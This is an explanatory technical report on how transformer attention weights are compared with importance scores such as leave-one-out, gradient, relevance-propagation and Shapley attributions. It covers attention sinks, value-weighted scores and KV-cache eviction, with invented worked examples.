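# Measuring Agreement Between Attention Weights and Importance Scores

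## Attention weights, importance scores and how they are compared

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, uses attention to combine information from different parts of its input. Attention gives each part a weight between 0 and 1, and people often take a large weight as a sign that the model relied on that part. An importance score comes from another procedure, such as deleting a word and measuring how much the output changes. Researchers compare the two largely because attention weights take almost no extra computation, so they could replace the more computationally demanding importance scores if the two agree. Whether they agree depends on the model and on how researchers set up the comparison.

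### What an attention head computes

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each position by a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture and the form of attention used in most later models. An attention head multiplies the vectors by learned matrices to obtain queries, keys and values. The query comes from the position the head is updating, and the keys and values come from the positions it can use information from.

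For one query q, the head first takes the dot product with each key kᵢ and divides by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors. This gives a match score for each position:

sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d

The softmax function then turns the match scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Finally the head adds up the values in those proportions to get its output:

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

For example, match scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are never negative and sum to one for each query, so one position can gain weight only if others lose it. In a model that writes text from left to right, a mask sets the weights on later positions to zero.

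A transformer has many such heads in each layer and stacks many layers. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves and eight heads in every attention block. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 80 layers of 64 heads for Llama-3.1-70B (5,120 heads in total) and 88 layers of 96 heads for Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 (8,448 in total). Each head's output passes through its own matrix, and the layer adds up the results (Cunningham and Cirone, *Contribution Weights*, 2026). The attention weights sum to one within every head, regardless of how much that head adds to the layer's total.

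Some newer models do not compute a softmax weight for each token in every layer. Qwen3.5 uses ordinary softmax attention only in every fourth layer, 15 of 60 in its largest version, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The other layers use linear attention, which has no softmax weights to read. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that compresses the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry before attention runs, so each weight belongs to a small group of tokens. In this report, an item is therefore whatever unit the comparison scores, such as a token, a sentence, a passage or a region of an image.

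### Why people read the weights as importance

Researchers were reading attention weights as importance before the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, gave a translation network a weighted sum of the same form, over the words of the source sentence. They described each weight as reflecting the importance of a source word for the network's next step, and they plotted the weights as grids of grey squares. The plots looked right. For example, when the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, it aligned "zone" with "Area" first, then aligned the next French words with "Economic" and "European", in that order. Vaswani and colleagues likewise suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed examples.

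Attention weights are often read as measures of importance, partly because they make attractive pictures and partly because each weight is the coefficient on an item's value in the sum. An item with a weight of zero adds nothing to that head's output, and an item with a weight of one supplies all of it. The prevailing hypothesis, as *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes it, goes further and holds that a token with high attention has a meaningful influence on the representation or prediction at the position attending to it. That step needs evidence, because much computation follows the sum. Yu and Ha (2026) point out in *Warranted Attention* that a passage resembling a question can draw attention without supporting the answer. Checking the hypothesis by correlating weights with importance scores goes back to Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*.

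A large literature followed, much of it on small recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the debate and found only a few studies of attention as explanation in models with many heads. Work since then has moved to large language models, where researchers must first choose which attention weights to compare with the importance scores.

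### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat map of attention weights can be judged separately on whether it is plausible and whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model's reasoning, which may be worse than having no explanation.

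Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because they could spot the model's errors from the odd-looking maps, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model made its decisions. They conclude from cases like this that human judgement of an explanation, and human-made labels of what should matter, can test only plausibility.

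In an early comparison, *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) checked attention weights against word alignments from a separate alignment program and found that the two did not always match. This mismatch is evidence about how well attention can substitute for word alignment, but it doesn't show which source words the translation model used. Determining that requires importance scores computed from the translation model itself.

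Even then the test is indirect, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers instead assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary across tasks and models. One such proxy is to remove an item and observe how the output changes. This assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg find in all heat-map explanations. One number per item can't show that two sentences matter only together. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short of the full model loses information, so it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs. A measure of agreement fits that graded view better than a binary label of "explanation" or "not explanation".

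### Who relies on the comparison

Attention weights are used to produce citations as well as to explain single predictions. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use them to estimate which parts of a document influenced a model's answer, so that a reader can check the answer against those parts. They also use the estimates to delete unimportant passages and let the model answer again, which improved its answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two passages hidden among distractors. They chose attention weights to save computation. Measuring influence by removal takes another run of the model for every removal, and the alternatives that matched their method needed at least 32 runs per example, whereas the model already computes the weights when it generates the answer. These citations mark passages that influenced the answer, but agreement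 with removal effects does not show that the passages also support it.

Engineers also use attention weights as importance scores to save memory, not just to explain a model. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with every token. Eviction methods discard part of this cache. In the common design that *BeaconKV* (2026) describes, they score each stored token by the attention it receives from the most recent queries and keep the highest-scoring tokens that fit the memory budget. If attention is a poor guide to importance, the model loses information it needs later. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026), a survey of such systems, advises against judging a token's importance by attention alone and recommends the size of the stored vectors as a further signal. It adds that most systems keep a window of recent tokens and a few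 attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first, that receive much attention regardless of their content.

### The five choices in a comparison

Measuring whether attention weights agree with importance scores requires choosing an importance score, a way of combining heads and layers, a normalisation, a metric and a baseline. Studies differ on all five choices, so two that seem to contradict each other may have measured different things.

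The choice of importance score determines what it means for a model to have "relied on" an item. Ablation removes or masks an item, or its contribution, to see how the output changes. Ablating one item at a time gives leave-one-out scores. Other scores come from gradients, which measure the response to very small changes in the input, or from Shapley values, which average an item's effect over many combinations of the other items. The score also depends on which output the researcher tracks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues track the probability of the text the model generated, which measures an item's influence. Tracking the probability of the correct answer measures the item's utility, or how much it helps the model answer correctly. Utility can be negative, and it depends on a human-supplied answer, which Jacovi and Goldberg would keep out of any test of faithfulness.

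The next step is to combine the thousands of weights per item into one number, the attention score. *LLMs Explain't* describes averaging over heads, layers or both as the standard procedure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the plain average predicted removal effects poorly in Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, and they cite earlier work in which it worked well for some models and badly for others. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which predicts the effect of blocking regions of an image, instead gives a learned estimator one number per head for each region, or 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. Cache eviction methods conventionally use each layer's own attention to choose what that layer discards, but *Who Should Score the Cache?* (2026) reports that scores from the middle of the network work better.

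When an item is longer than one token, researchers must also choose how to combine its token weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the weights on all the tokens of a sentence, which raises the scores of longer sentences. The image study takes the mean over a region, so a region's score does not increase with its size.

The two lists may need normalising before they are compared because they have different forms. Weights from one head are shares of a fixed total, while removal effects can have any size and either sign. Some metrics accept only non-negative lists that sum to one, so using them requires a decision about how to handle negative effects. Researchers must also decide whether to include attention sinks and, if not, whether to rescale the remaining weights. Cunningham and Cirone left sinks out of their main removal tests because, they argue, deleting them does disproportionate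 damage to the results of attention-based measures and obscures which meaningful tokens matter. They separately report results with the sinks included.

The metric summarizes the agreement between the two lists as a single number. Rank correlation uses only the order of the items, while linear correlation also uses the sizes of the scores. Top-item overlap ignores everything below a cut-off. A divergence treats both lists as distributions and measures how much they differ. Instead of comparing the lists item by item, some studies delete a group of high-attention items and record the effect on the model's output.

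A correlation of 0.4 can be judged high or low only against a baseline. The minimum baseline is chance, which often produces sizeable correlations when there are few items. A rival method is a more demanding baseline. Cunningham and Cirone compared raw attention with three measures that also take the value vectors into account, and raw attention ranked last. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared averaged attention with gradients and with a simple model fitted to as many as 256 ablations of the same example. The fitted model shows roughly how well any method of that kind could do.

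### A five-item example

An invented example illustrates these choices. A model answers a question from an input of five items. Combining the attention weights across heads and layers gives each item one attention score. Each item also has an importance score, which is how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls when that item alone is removed.

| Item | Attention score | Drop in log-probability of the correct answer |
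|---|---|---|
| 1 (attention sink) | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.07 | −0.30 |

The right-hand column holds leave-one-out scores, which are utilities because they concern the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a drop of 1.50 means that the probability of the correct answer falls to between a fifth and a quarter of its original value. Item 5 has a negative score because removing it raises that probability, by a factor of about 1.35. The attention scores sum to one, while the leave-one-out scores sum to 1.72, a total with no special meaning.

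Item 1, an attention sink, is the most realistic row in the table. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, cite a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one even when a query finds nothing relevant, so the excess goes to a token that carries little information. Here the sink gets three times the attention of item 3 but has almost no effect on the answer. Among the other four items, the two with the most attention are also the two whose removal does the most harm, but item 5, which misleads the model, gets more than twice the attention of item 2, which helps it a little.

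## What the importance score measures

Researchers mostly test attention weights by comparing them with leave-one-out scores, gradients or Shapley values. These scores measure different properties of a model and can rank the same items differently, so a low correlation with attention may be due to the chosen score as much as to the attention weights.

### Leave-one-out scores

With f for the model's output and x for the full input, the leave-one-out score of item i is

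LOOᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, apply this to language models by taking f to be the log-probability of the response that the model has already given:

LOOᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

Here R is the response, Q the question, C the context and sᵢ one source within it, such as a sentence or a paragraph. After removing a source, the researcher measures how likely the model is to produce the original response, without having it write a new one. Scoring N sources takes N + 1 runs of the model. Liu and colleagues reduced the computation by a factor of more than 300 in some settings, partly by scoring whole paragraphs first and partly by using a small model in place of a large one.

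The formula does not specify what removing an item involves, and that choice can turn a large score into zero.

### Removing text, cached entries or attention contributions

The most thorough way to remove an item is to delete its text and run the model again, so that the keys and values of every later token are computed without it. In a left-to-right model, the deletion doesn't change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so Liu and colleagues reuse the stored ones. This saves about half of the computation and leaves the scores the same apart from rounding.

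A researcher can also let the model process the full text and then delete the item's entries from the KV cache. This takes less computation, but it leaves traces of the item in the entries for later tokens, which were computed using it. For example, if a document names a city once and then writes "the city", the stored vectors for "the city" may already hold the name. *KVEraser* (2026) describes the later part of the cache as contaminated by the deleted span, and exact erasure requires processing everything after the span again. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) distinguishes hiding an old record from recomputing the later text without it, since hiding the record leaves the later keys, values and positions unchanged. A score from cache deletion can therefore be near zero for an item that the model used heavily while processing the text. The score measures only what queries after the deletion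 would have taken directly from the item, which is closer to what their attention weights describe.

The narrowest removal happens inside a single attention head, whose output o is the sum of the terms aⱼvⱼ. A researcher can set the item's term aᵢvᵢ to zero and leave the rest alone, so that the remaining weights sum to less than one. The alternative is to scale the remaining weights back up until they sum to one again:

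- without renormalising: o₋ᵢ = o − aᵢvᵢ
- with renormalising: o₋ᵢ = (o − aᵢvᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ)

*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses the second formula, with a tiny constant in the denominator for stability. As *MomentKV* (2026) points out, ordinary cache eviction has the same effect, because it passes the weight of the discarded tokens on to the ones it keeps. One formula can show a large change in the output where the other shows none. Suppose an item has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 (a single number, for simplicity), and the other items' values also average 4 under their weights, so the head outputs 4. Zeroing the item's term halves the output to 2, while renormalising leaves it at 4. Zeroing shows how much the item contributed to the sum, while renormalising shows what the head would have produced without the item, given the same query and the same other items.

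### Deleting, masking or replacing an item

Removing a word from the input may also produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because the model has lost information. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives an example sentence in which deleting a word disturbs the attention among the remaining words more than replacing it with the placeholder for unknown words does. The paper advises against using the placeholder that models such as BERT, a 2018 text encoder, learn to fill in during training. The model would predict a word that fits the context, which would make the removed word's score too small.

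A third option is to leave the token in place and stop the other tokens from attending to it. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) computes its leave-one-out scores this way. The other tokens keep their original positions, but the paper still lists a possible mismatch with the training data as a limitation. *IHDec* (2026), which measures the influence of whole prompt components, adds that the output may change because the prompt is shorter, positions have changed or attention has moved elsewhere. A neutral replacement of the same length would rule out the first two explanations.

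The value that replaces a missing item is part of the score's definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). They use integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference point to the actual input. With (0, 0) as the reference, each input gets a score of ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second has changed. Both sets of scores are correct for their reference points, even though the model and its output are the same.

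### Measuring the change in the output

A language model's output is a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher needs a rule for reducing the change between two such lists to one number. Jain and Wallace used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each list with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

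JSD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/mₖ)

*IHDec* uses this measure because swapping the two lists doesn't change its value and it lies between 0 and log 2, which makes scores comparable across prompts and models. The third common choice is the drop in the log-probability of a particular answer, as in Liu and colleagues' formula.

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to answers A, B and C. Removing each of three items in turn changes these probabilities as follows.

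| Item removed | New probabilities of A, B, C | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Drop in log-probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.41 |
| Y | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.033 | −0.29 |
| Z | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.052 | 0.00 |

The three items are equally important by total variation distance. Item Z is the most important by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it has no effect on the log-probability of A. Only the change in log-probability shows that X supports answer A and Y works against it, since the two distances have no sign. This change depends on the ratio of the probabilities, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. An item can therefore get a high score for halving the probability of an answer that the model was already unlikely to give.

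### Gradients with attention held fixed

For the word at position t, Jain and Wallace computed the size of the prediction's slope:

gₜ = |∂y/∂xₜ|

where y is the model's prediction and xₜ is the input entry that marks which word stands there. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every word at once, so they cost far less than leave-one-out scores. But a gradient gives only the slope at the current input. A word can have a small gradient and still change the prediction a great deal when it disappears.

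In a model with attention, a change in the input can affect a head's output in two ways. It can change the values the head adds up, and it can change the weights. The product rule of calculus separates them:

∂o/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ (∂vⱼ/∂xᵢ) + Σⱼ vⱼ (∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Jain and Wallace kept only the first part by blocking the gradient at the attention layer. They reasoned that a heat map shows the weights the model used, so the score should measure how the prediction responds to a word while those weights stay fixed. The full gradient also includes the word's effect on the attention weights. For instance, the word "when" in a question may matter mostly because it directs attention towards dates, and a gradient with attention held fixed leaves that effect out. Leave-one-out scores include it, since the model recomputes attention after the word is removed. Jain and Wallace reported comparable results with leave-one-out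 scores, and the two kinds of score generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

Holding attention fixed when computing gradients can also make them agree with attention weights partly by construction. Jain and Wallace tested a simple model in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. In this model, the fixed-attention gradient of a word equals its attention weight multiplied by other factors, so the weight appears on both sides of the comparison. On short sentences from film reviews, the rank correlation between gradients and attention was 0.69 in the simple model and about 0.4 in a recurrent network that mixes information between words. The shared factor cannot explain the whole gap, because agreement with leave-one-out scores was also higher in the simple model, by about 0.375 on average across the datasets.

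### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, but it divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn, so that the shares at every layer add up to the original score. At an attention layer, the method needs a rule for dividing the score between the weights and the values. The AttnLRP variant gives half to each and passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The CP-LRP variant treats the weights as constants and gives everything to the values.

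You et al. compared both variants with leave-one-out scores in BERT. Treating the weights as constants raised the average linear correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.52 on short film-review sentences, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 on full-length IMDB reviews. They suggest the gain may be smaller on IMDB because words in longer texts are more correlated with one another. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together and ignores the values, had correlations of 0.08 and 0.04 on the two datasets, respectively.

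This result may seem odd, since leave-one-out lets attention change and the better variant does not. You and colleagues attribute it to the rule for passing credit back through the softmax. The rule uses a linear approximation around the current match scores, which can be badly wrong about the effect of removing a token entirely. It also spreads credit evenly when the match scores are all alike, even if none of the items matters. The finding therefore concerns the quality of the propagation rule and does not show that changes in attention are unimportant to the model. However, AttnLRP did slightly better than the constant-weight variant on the short sentences when the researchers removed words cumulatively in order of their scores.

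They also found a more basic difference, which is that equal-split credits depend on how a network computes a function, but leave-one-out scores don't. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the equal-split rule gives the numbers credits of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both networks, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero, but these scores add up to 72, three times the output.

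### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid that overcounting. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let N be the set of n items and v(S) the model's output when only the items in S are present, measured so that the empty set scores zero. The Shapley value of item i is

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The bracket is what item i adds to a set. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when all the items arrive in random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount an item adds on arrival. In the product example, with zero standing for a missing number, each of the three numbers gets 8.

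The leave-one-out score is the term in this average where item i arrives last, and it has a weight of 1/n. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions: the scores add up to the total output, interchangeable items get equal scores, an item that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for two payoffs added together are the sums of the separate scores. Exact values take a lot of computation because n items have 2ⁿ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 items, beyond which researchers sample random orders. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which scores the documents a search system passes to a language model, also finds exact computation feasible only for small numbers of documents.

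Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, except in trivial cases. Shapley values must add up to the payoff, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the payoff to be the total attention in the network. Each position that attends to others adds exactly 1 to this total, however much attention it receives, so its Shapley value would have to be 1. Attention weights can't meet this requirement because different positions receive different amounts of attention. The argument depends on this choice of payoff, since any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of a game in which a set is worth the sum of its members' numbers. It doesn't settle how closely attention weights can agree with the Shapley values of a payoff that people care about, such as the probability of an answer.

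### Redundant items

Leave-one-out and Shapley values differ most when items duplicate each other. Suppose two identical passages both contain the answer to a question, and the model needs only one of them. Let the output be 1 if it answers correctly and 0 otherwise:

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1, v({1, 2}) = 1

Removing either passage leaves the other, so the output stays at 1 and both leave-one-out scores are 0. The Shapley values average over the two orders in which the passages can be added. Whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each passage gets ½. Attention may well split evenly too if the two passages produce the same match scores, though in practice their different positions can make the weights unequal. Equal weights would match the Shapley values here but disagree badly with the leave-one-out scores.

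Gradients can fail in the same way. A smooth version of this example is v = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), where each x is 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it is absent. When both passages are present, the gradient with respect to each x is zero.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, applied leave-one-out and Shapley scores to the same small network, which rates sets of sentences, and found that leave-one-out greatly underrated duplicated supporting sentences. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in a team of AI agents where each agent has an identical clone. But Chen and colleagues also report that leave-one-out can be faster and more accurate on their ordinary benchmarks, because their Shapley values come from random samples and vary more. Redundancy is also not always a serious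 problem. Liu and colleagues found that, on HotpotQA, the score for removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the scores for its sentences. Heavy duplication within paragraphs would have made the paragraph score much larger than that sum. Duplication is a bigger risk between documents, since a search for one question tends to return several that overlap.

Shapley values don't distinguish between a model that needs both passages and one that can answer from either alone. If the model needs both, v is 1 only when both are present, so each passage has a leave-one-out score of 1. The Shapley values are ½ and ½ in both cases.

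| Situation | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| The model needs both passages | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Agreement with Shapley values therefore cannot show whether an item was necessary for the model's output. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two situations, but in the first they cannot separate a duplicated passage from an irrelevant one, which would require removing both copies together.

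### Influence and utility

Any of these scores measures influence if it tracks the log-probability of the model's own answer, and utility if it tracks the log-probability of the correct answer. The two are equal when the model answers correctly and differ when it is wrong.

Yu and Ha measured utility in five families of tasks, most of them outside language. They trained one small specialised model for each family and examined 128 examples in each of three training runs. For each example, they took the five items with the most attention and evaluated the model on all 32 subsets of them, leaving the other items in place. They removed an item by setting its weighted value to zero without renormalising. They then computed an exact Shapley value for each of the five items, using a payoff such as the log-probability of the correct passage.

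| Task | Dataset and model | Rank correlation of attention and utility | Examples where the top item has negative utility | Top-five items with negative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting links in a changing network | LastFM, DyGFormer | 0.094 | 43.5% | 42.7% |
| Predicting the type of the next event | Retweets, AttNHP | 0.019 | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| Selecting supporting passages | HotpotQA, FiD | −0.083 | 54.2% | 49.9% |
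| Predicting the place of the next event | Earthquake, DeepSTPP | 0.083 | 50.0% | 42.2% |
| Completing dated facts | GDELT, xERTE | −0.010 | 54.4% | 53.6% |

The correlations are all close to zero, and in roughly half of the examples the item with the most attention had negative utility, meaning it made the correct answer less likely. The last column gives the same rate for all five top items, which was between 42.2% and 53.6%. In three of the five tasks, the two rates differ by at most one percentage point. The widest gap, for earthquakes, comes with a standard deviation of almost 28 points between training runs. Picking the most attended item was thus no better than picking one of the five at random, and not clearly worse.

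The result doesn't show whether the top five items were more useful than those below them, and comparing only highly attended items tends to lower a correlation. Counting negative signs also ignores the size of each harm. When Yu and Ha used the correct answers to keep only the best subset of the five items, the ranking score for supporting passages (from 0 to 1) rose by 0.0425. For dated facts it rose by 0.0001, although more than half of those items counted as harmful.

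In a separate experiment on HotpotQA, Yu and Ha fine-tuned a text encoder to pick out supporting sentences and compared its attention with human labels. Supporting sentences received an average attention of 0.0129, less than the 0.0194 for randomly chosen distractors. They then trained a gate that can shrink each item's contribution after attention has set the weights. The gate let through 89% of the contribution from supporting sentences and 47% from random distractors, so the model could learn to tell them apart even though the attention weights did not. The ranking of supporting sentences improved only slightly, from 0.9111 to 0.9141.

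A model can rely heavily on an item that has low utility. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the correct answer 0.3, largely because of one outdated passage. Without that passage, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8. The passage's influence on the model's own answer is log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25, while its utility is log(0.3/0.8), or about −0.98. A heat map that highlights this passage correctly shows what the model relied on, but a comparison with utility would count it as a failure. The near-zero correlations that Yu and Ha found could therefore occur even if attention weights track influence well. They give more reason for caution to anyone who uses attention to decide which passages help a model answer correctly.

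## Why an attention weight differs from the effect of removing the item

An item's attention weight can differ from the effect of removing it, even within a single attention head. The head outputs a weighted sum of values, so the effect of removing an item depends on its value as well as its weight. This effect has an exact formula for one head and one query.

### The change in one head's output

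Removing item i and renormalising turns the head's output o into (o − aᵢvᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ). Subtracting o, written as (1 − aᵢ)o / (1 − aᵢ), leaves aᵢo − aᵢvᵢ in the numerator. Without renormalising, the head only loses the term aᵢvᵢ. The two changes are:

- with renormalising: o₋ᵢ − o = aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ) · (o − vᵢ)
- without renormalising: o₋ᵢ − o = −aᵢvᵢ

*CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves the first formula and uses the length of the change to decide which tokens to discard from the KV cache. The formula's first factor depends only on the weight and grows faster than the weight. Weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give factors of 0.11, 1 and 9. The second factor is the difference between the current output and the item's value, so removing an item whose value equals the output changes nothing, however large its weight (short of 1).

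In the following invented example, a head attends to three items with two-dimensional values, and its output is (2.2, 2.0).

| Item | Weight | Value | Change with renormalising | Length | Change without renormalising | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (2, 2) | (0.30, 0.00) | 0.30 | (−1.2, −1.2) | 1.70 |
| B | 0.2 | (6, 1) | (−0.95, 0.25) | 0.98 | (−1.2, −0.2) | 1.22 |
| C | 0.2 | (−1, 3) | (0.80, −0.25) | 0.84 | (0.2, −0.6) | 0.63 |

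When the remaining weights are renormalised, removing A has the smallest effect, less than a third of B's, even though A has the largest weight, three times that of B. The values of B and C lie on opposite sides of A's value, so without A they average (2.5, 2.0), which is close to the original output. Without renormalising, removing A has the largest effect.

### Attention sinks under the two formulas

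The two formulas differ most for attention sinks. When no token is relevant to a head, the head can put most of its weight on a token whose value is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the position it is updating. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes this as an approximate "no-op", an operation that leaves its input nearly unchanged. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is usually the sink in models that read from left to right because every later position can attend to it, while its own vector never takes in information from other tokens.

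*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token receives 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

If the sink's value is zero, it contributes nothing to the output, whatever its weight. The formula without renormalising therefore gives a change of −aᵢ · 0 = 0. The formula with renormalising gives a change of aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ) · o, so the new output is o/(1 − aᵢ), which points in the same direction but is longer. If the sink had a weight of 0.7, a head that was adding very little now adds 3.3 times as much. This may help explain why evicting the first few tokens from the cache makes a streaming model collapse, since eviction renormalises the remaining weights.

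There is good evidence that many sinks have small values. Su and colleagues list confirmations in BERT, vision transformers, LLaMA and OLMo, though they say it remains unclear how training shrinks these values. But a large weight on a token doesn't guarantee that its value is small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in the image model DINOv2-G. Many sinks in the early and middle layers had values less than a fifth of the usual length. Some sinks in deeper layers had values of ordinary length and passed the same content to every position that attended to them.

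Fesser and colleagues then intervened on both kinds of sink. When a sink's value vector was already near zero, setting it to zero barely changed the model's final representations, but removing the attention to that sink disrupted them, as the two formulas predict. The model was sensitive to losing the contribution of sinks with ordinary values. The two kinds look alike on an attention map, so distinguishing them requires the value vectors.

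### Scores that include the value vector

The simplest correction is value-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of the item's value vector. This product equals the length of the change in the head's output when the item is removed without renormalising the other weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, applied the method to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia, measuring each value vector after the head's output matrix. Raw weights were very large for punctuation and for the tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of its segments, but the products for these tokens were generally small.

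The rank correlation between weight and value length was −0.69 for the tokens that mark the ends of segments, so large weights tended to go with short values. For ordinary tokens, there was almost no correlation (−0.06). BERT also gave common words shorter values without giving them smaller weights. In a translation model, value-weighted attention produced more accurate word alignments than raw weights did.

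Multiplying by length still ignores direction and everything the layer does after attention. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing, which covers more of the computation. It sets one token's value to zero in every head of a layer, keeps all queries and keys, and runs the rest of that layer. The attention weights therefore stay the same, so the token's value is removed without renormalising. The score is the cosine distance between a position's old vector and its new one at the end of the layer.

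The paper tested the scores on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT had to fill in the hidden verb, and the researchers measured how much of each score fell on the deciding word. Raw attention did worse than random scores, value-weighted attention did much better, and value zeroing did best across all layers. The test partly measures plausibility, because grammar rather than the model determines which word should matter. But BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time, so it must have used the deciding word in at least one layer, though not necessarily in all of them.

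Contribution weights, from Cunningham and Cirone, also take direction into account. They measure how much of the output's length comes from each item:

cᵢ = (o · aᵢvᵢ) / ‖o‖² = aᵢ · (‖vᵢ‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, vᵢ)

Here ‖o‖ is the length of o, and vᵢ is the value after the head's output matrix. The scores sum to one like attention weights, but an item whose value points against the output gets a negative score. In the three-item example (ignoring the output matrix), A, B and C get 0.57, 0.34 and 0.09. A comes first because the scores are shares of the existing sum, not a description of what the head would produce after renormalising.

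Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure by removing tokens from four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each layer, they set the values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If a score is good, removing the top tokens should cause a large rise and removing the bottom tokens a small one. On school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best on both tests for every model and removal rate. Adding direction improved the results more than adding length did. When they ranked tokens across all layers together, the advantage was smaller but held in most conditions.

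These tests set values to zero without renormalising, which is the kind of removal that contribution weights describe. They are strong evidence that attention weights leave out something the model uses, but they don't show that contribution weights would also best predict the effect of deleting text or evicting tokens.

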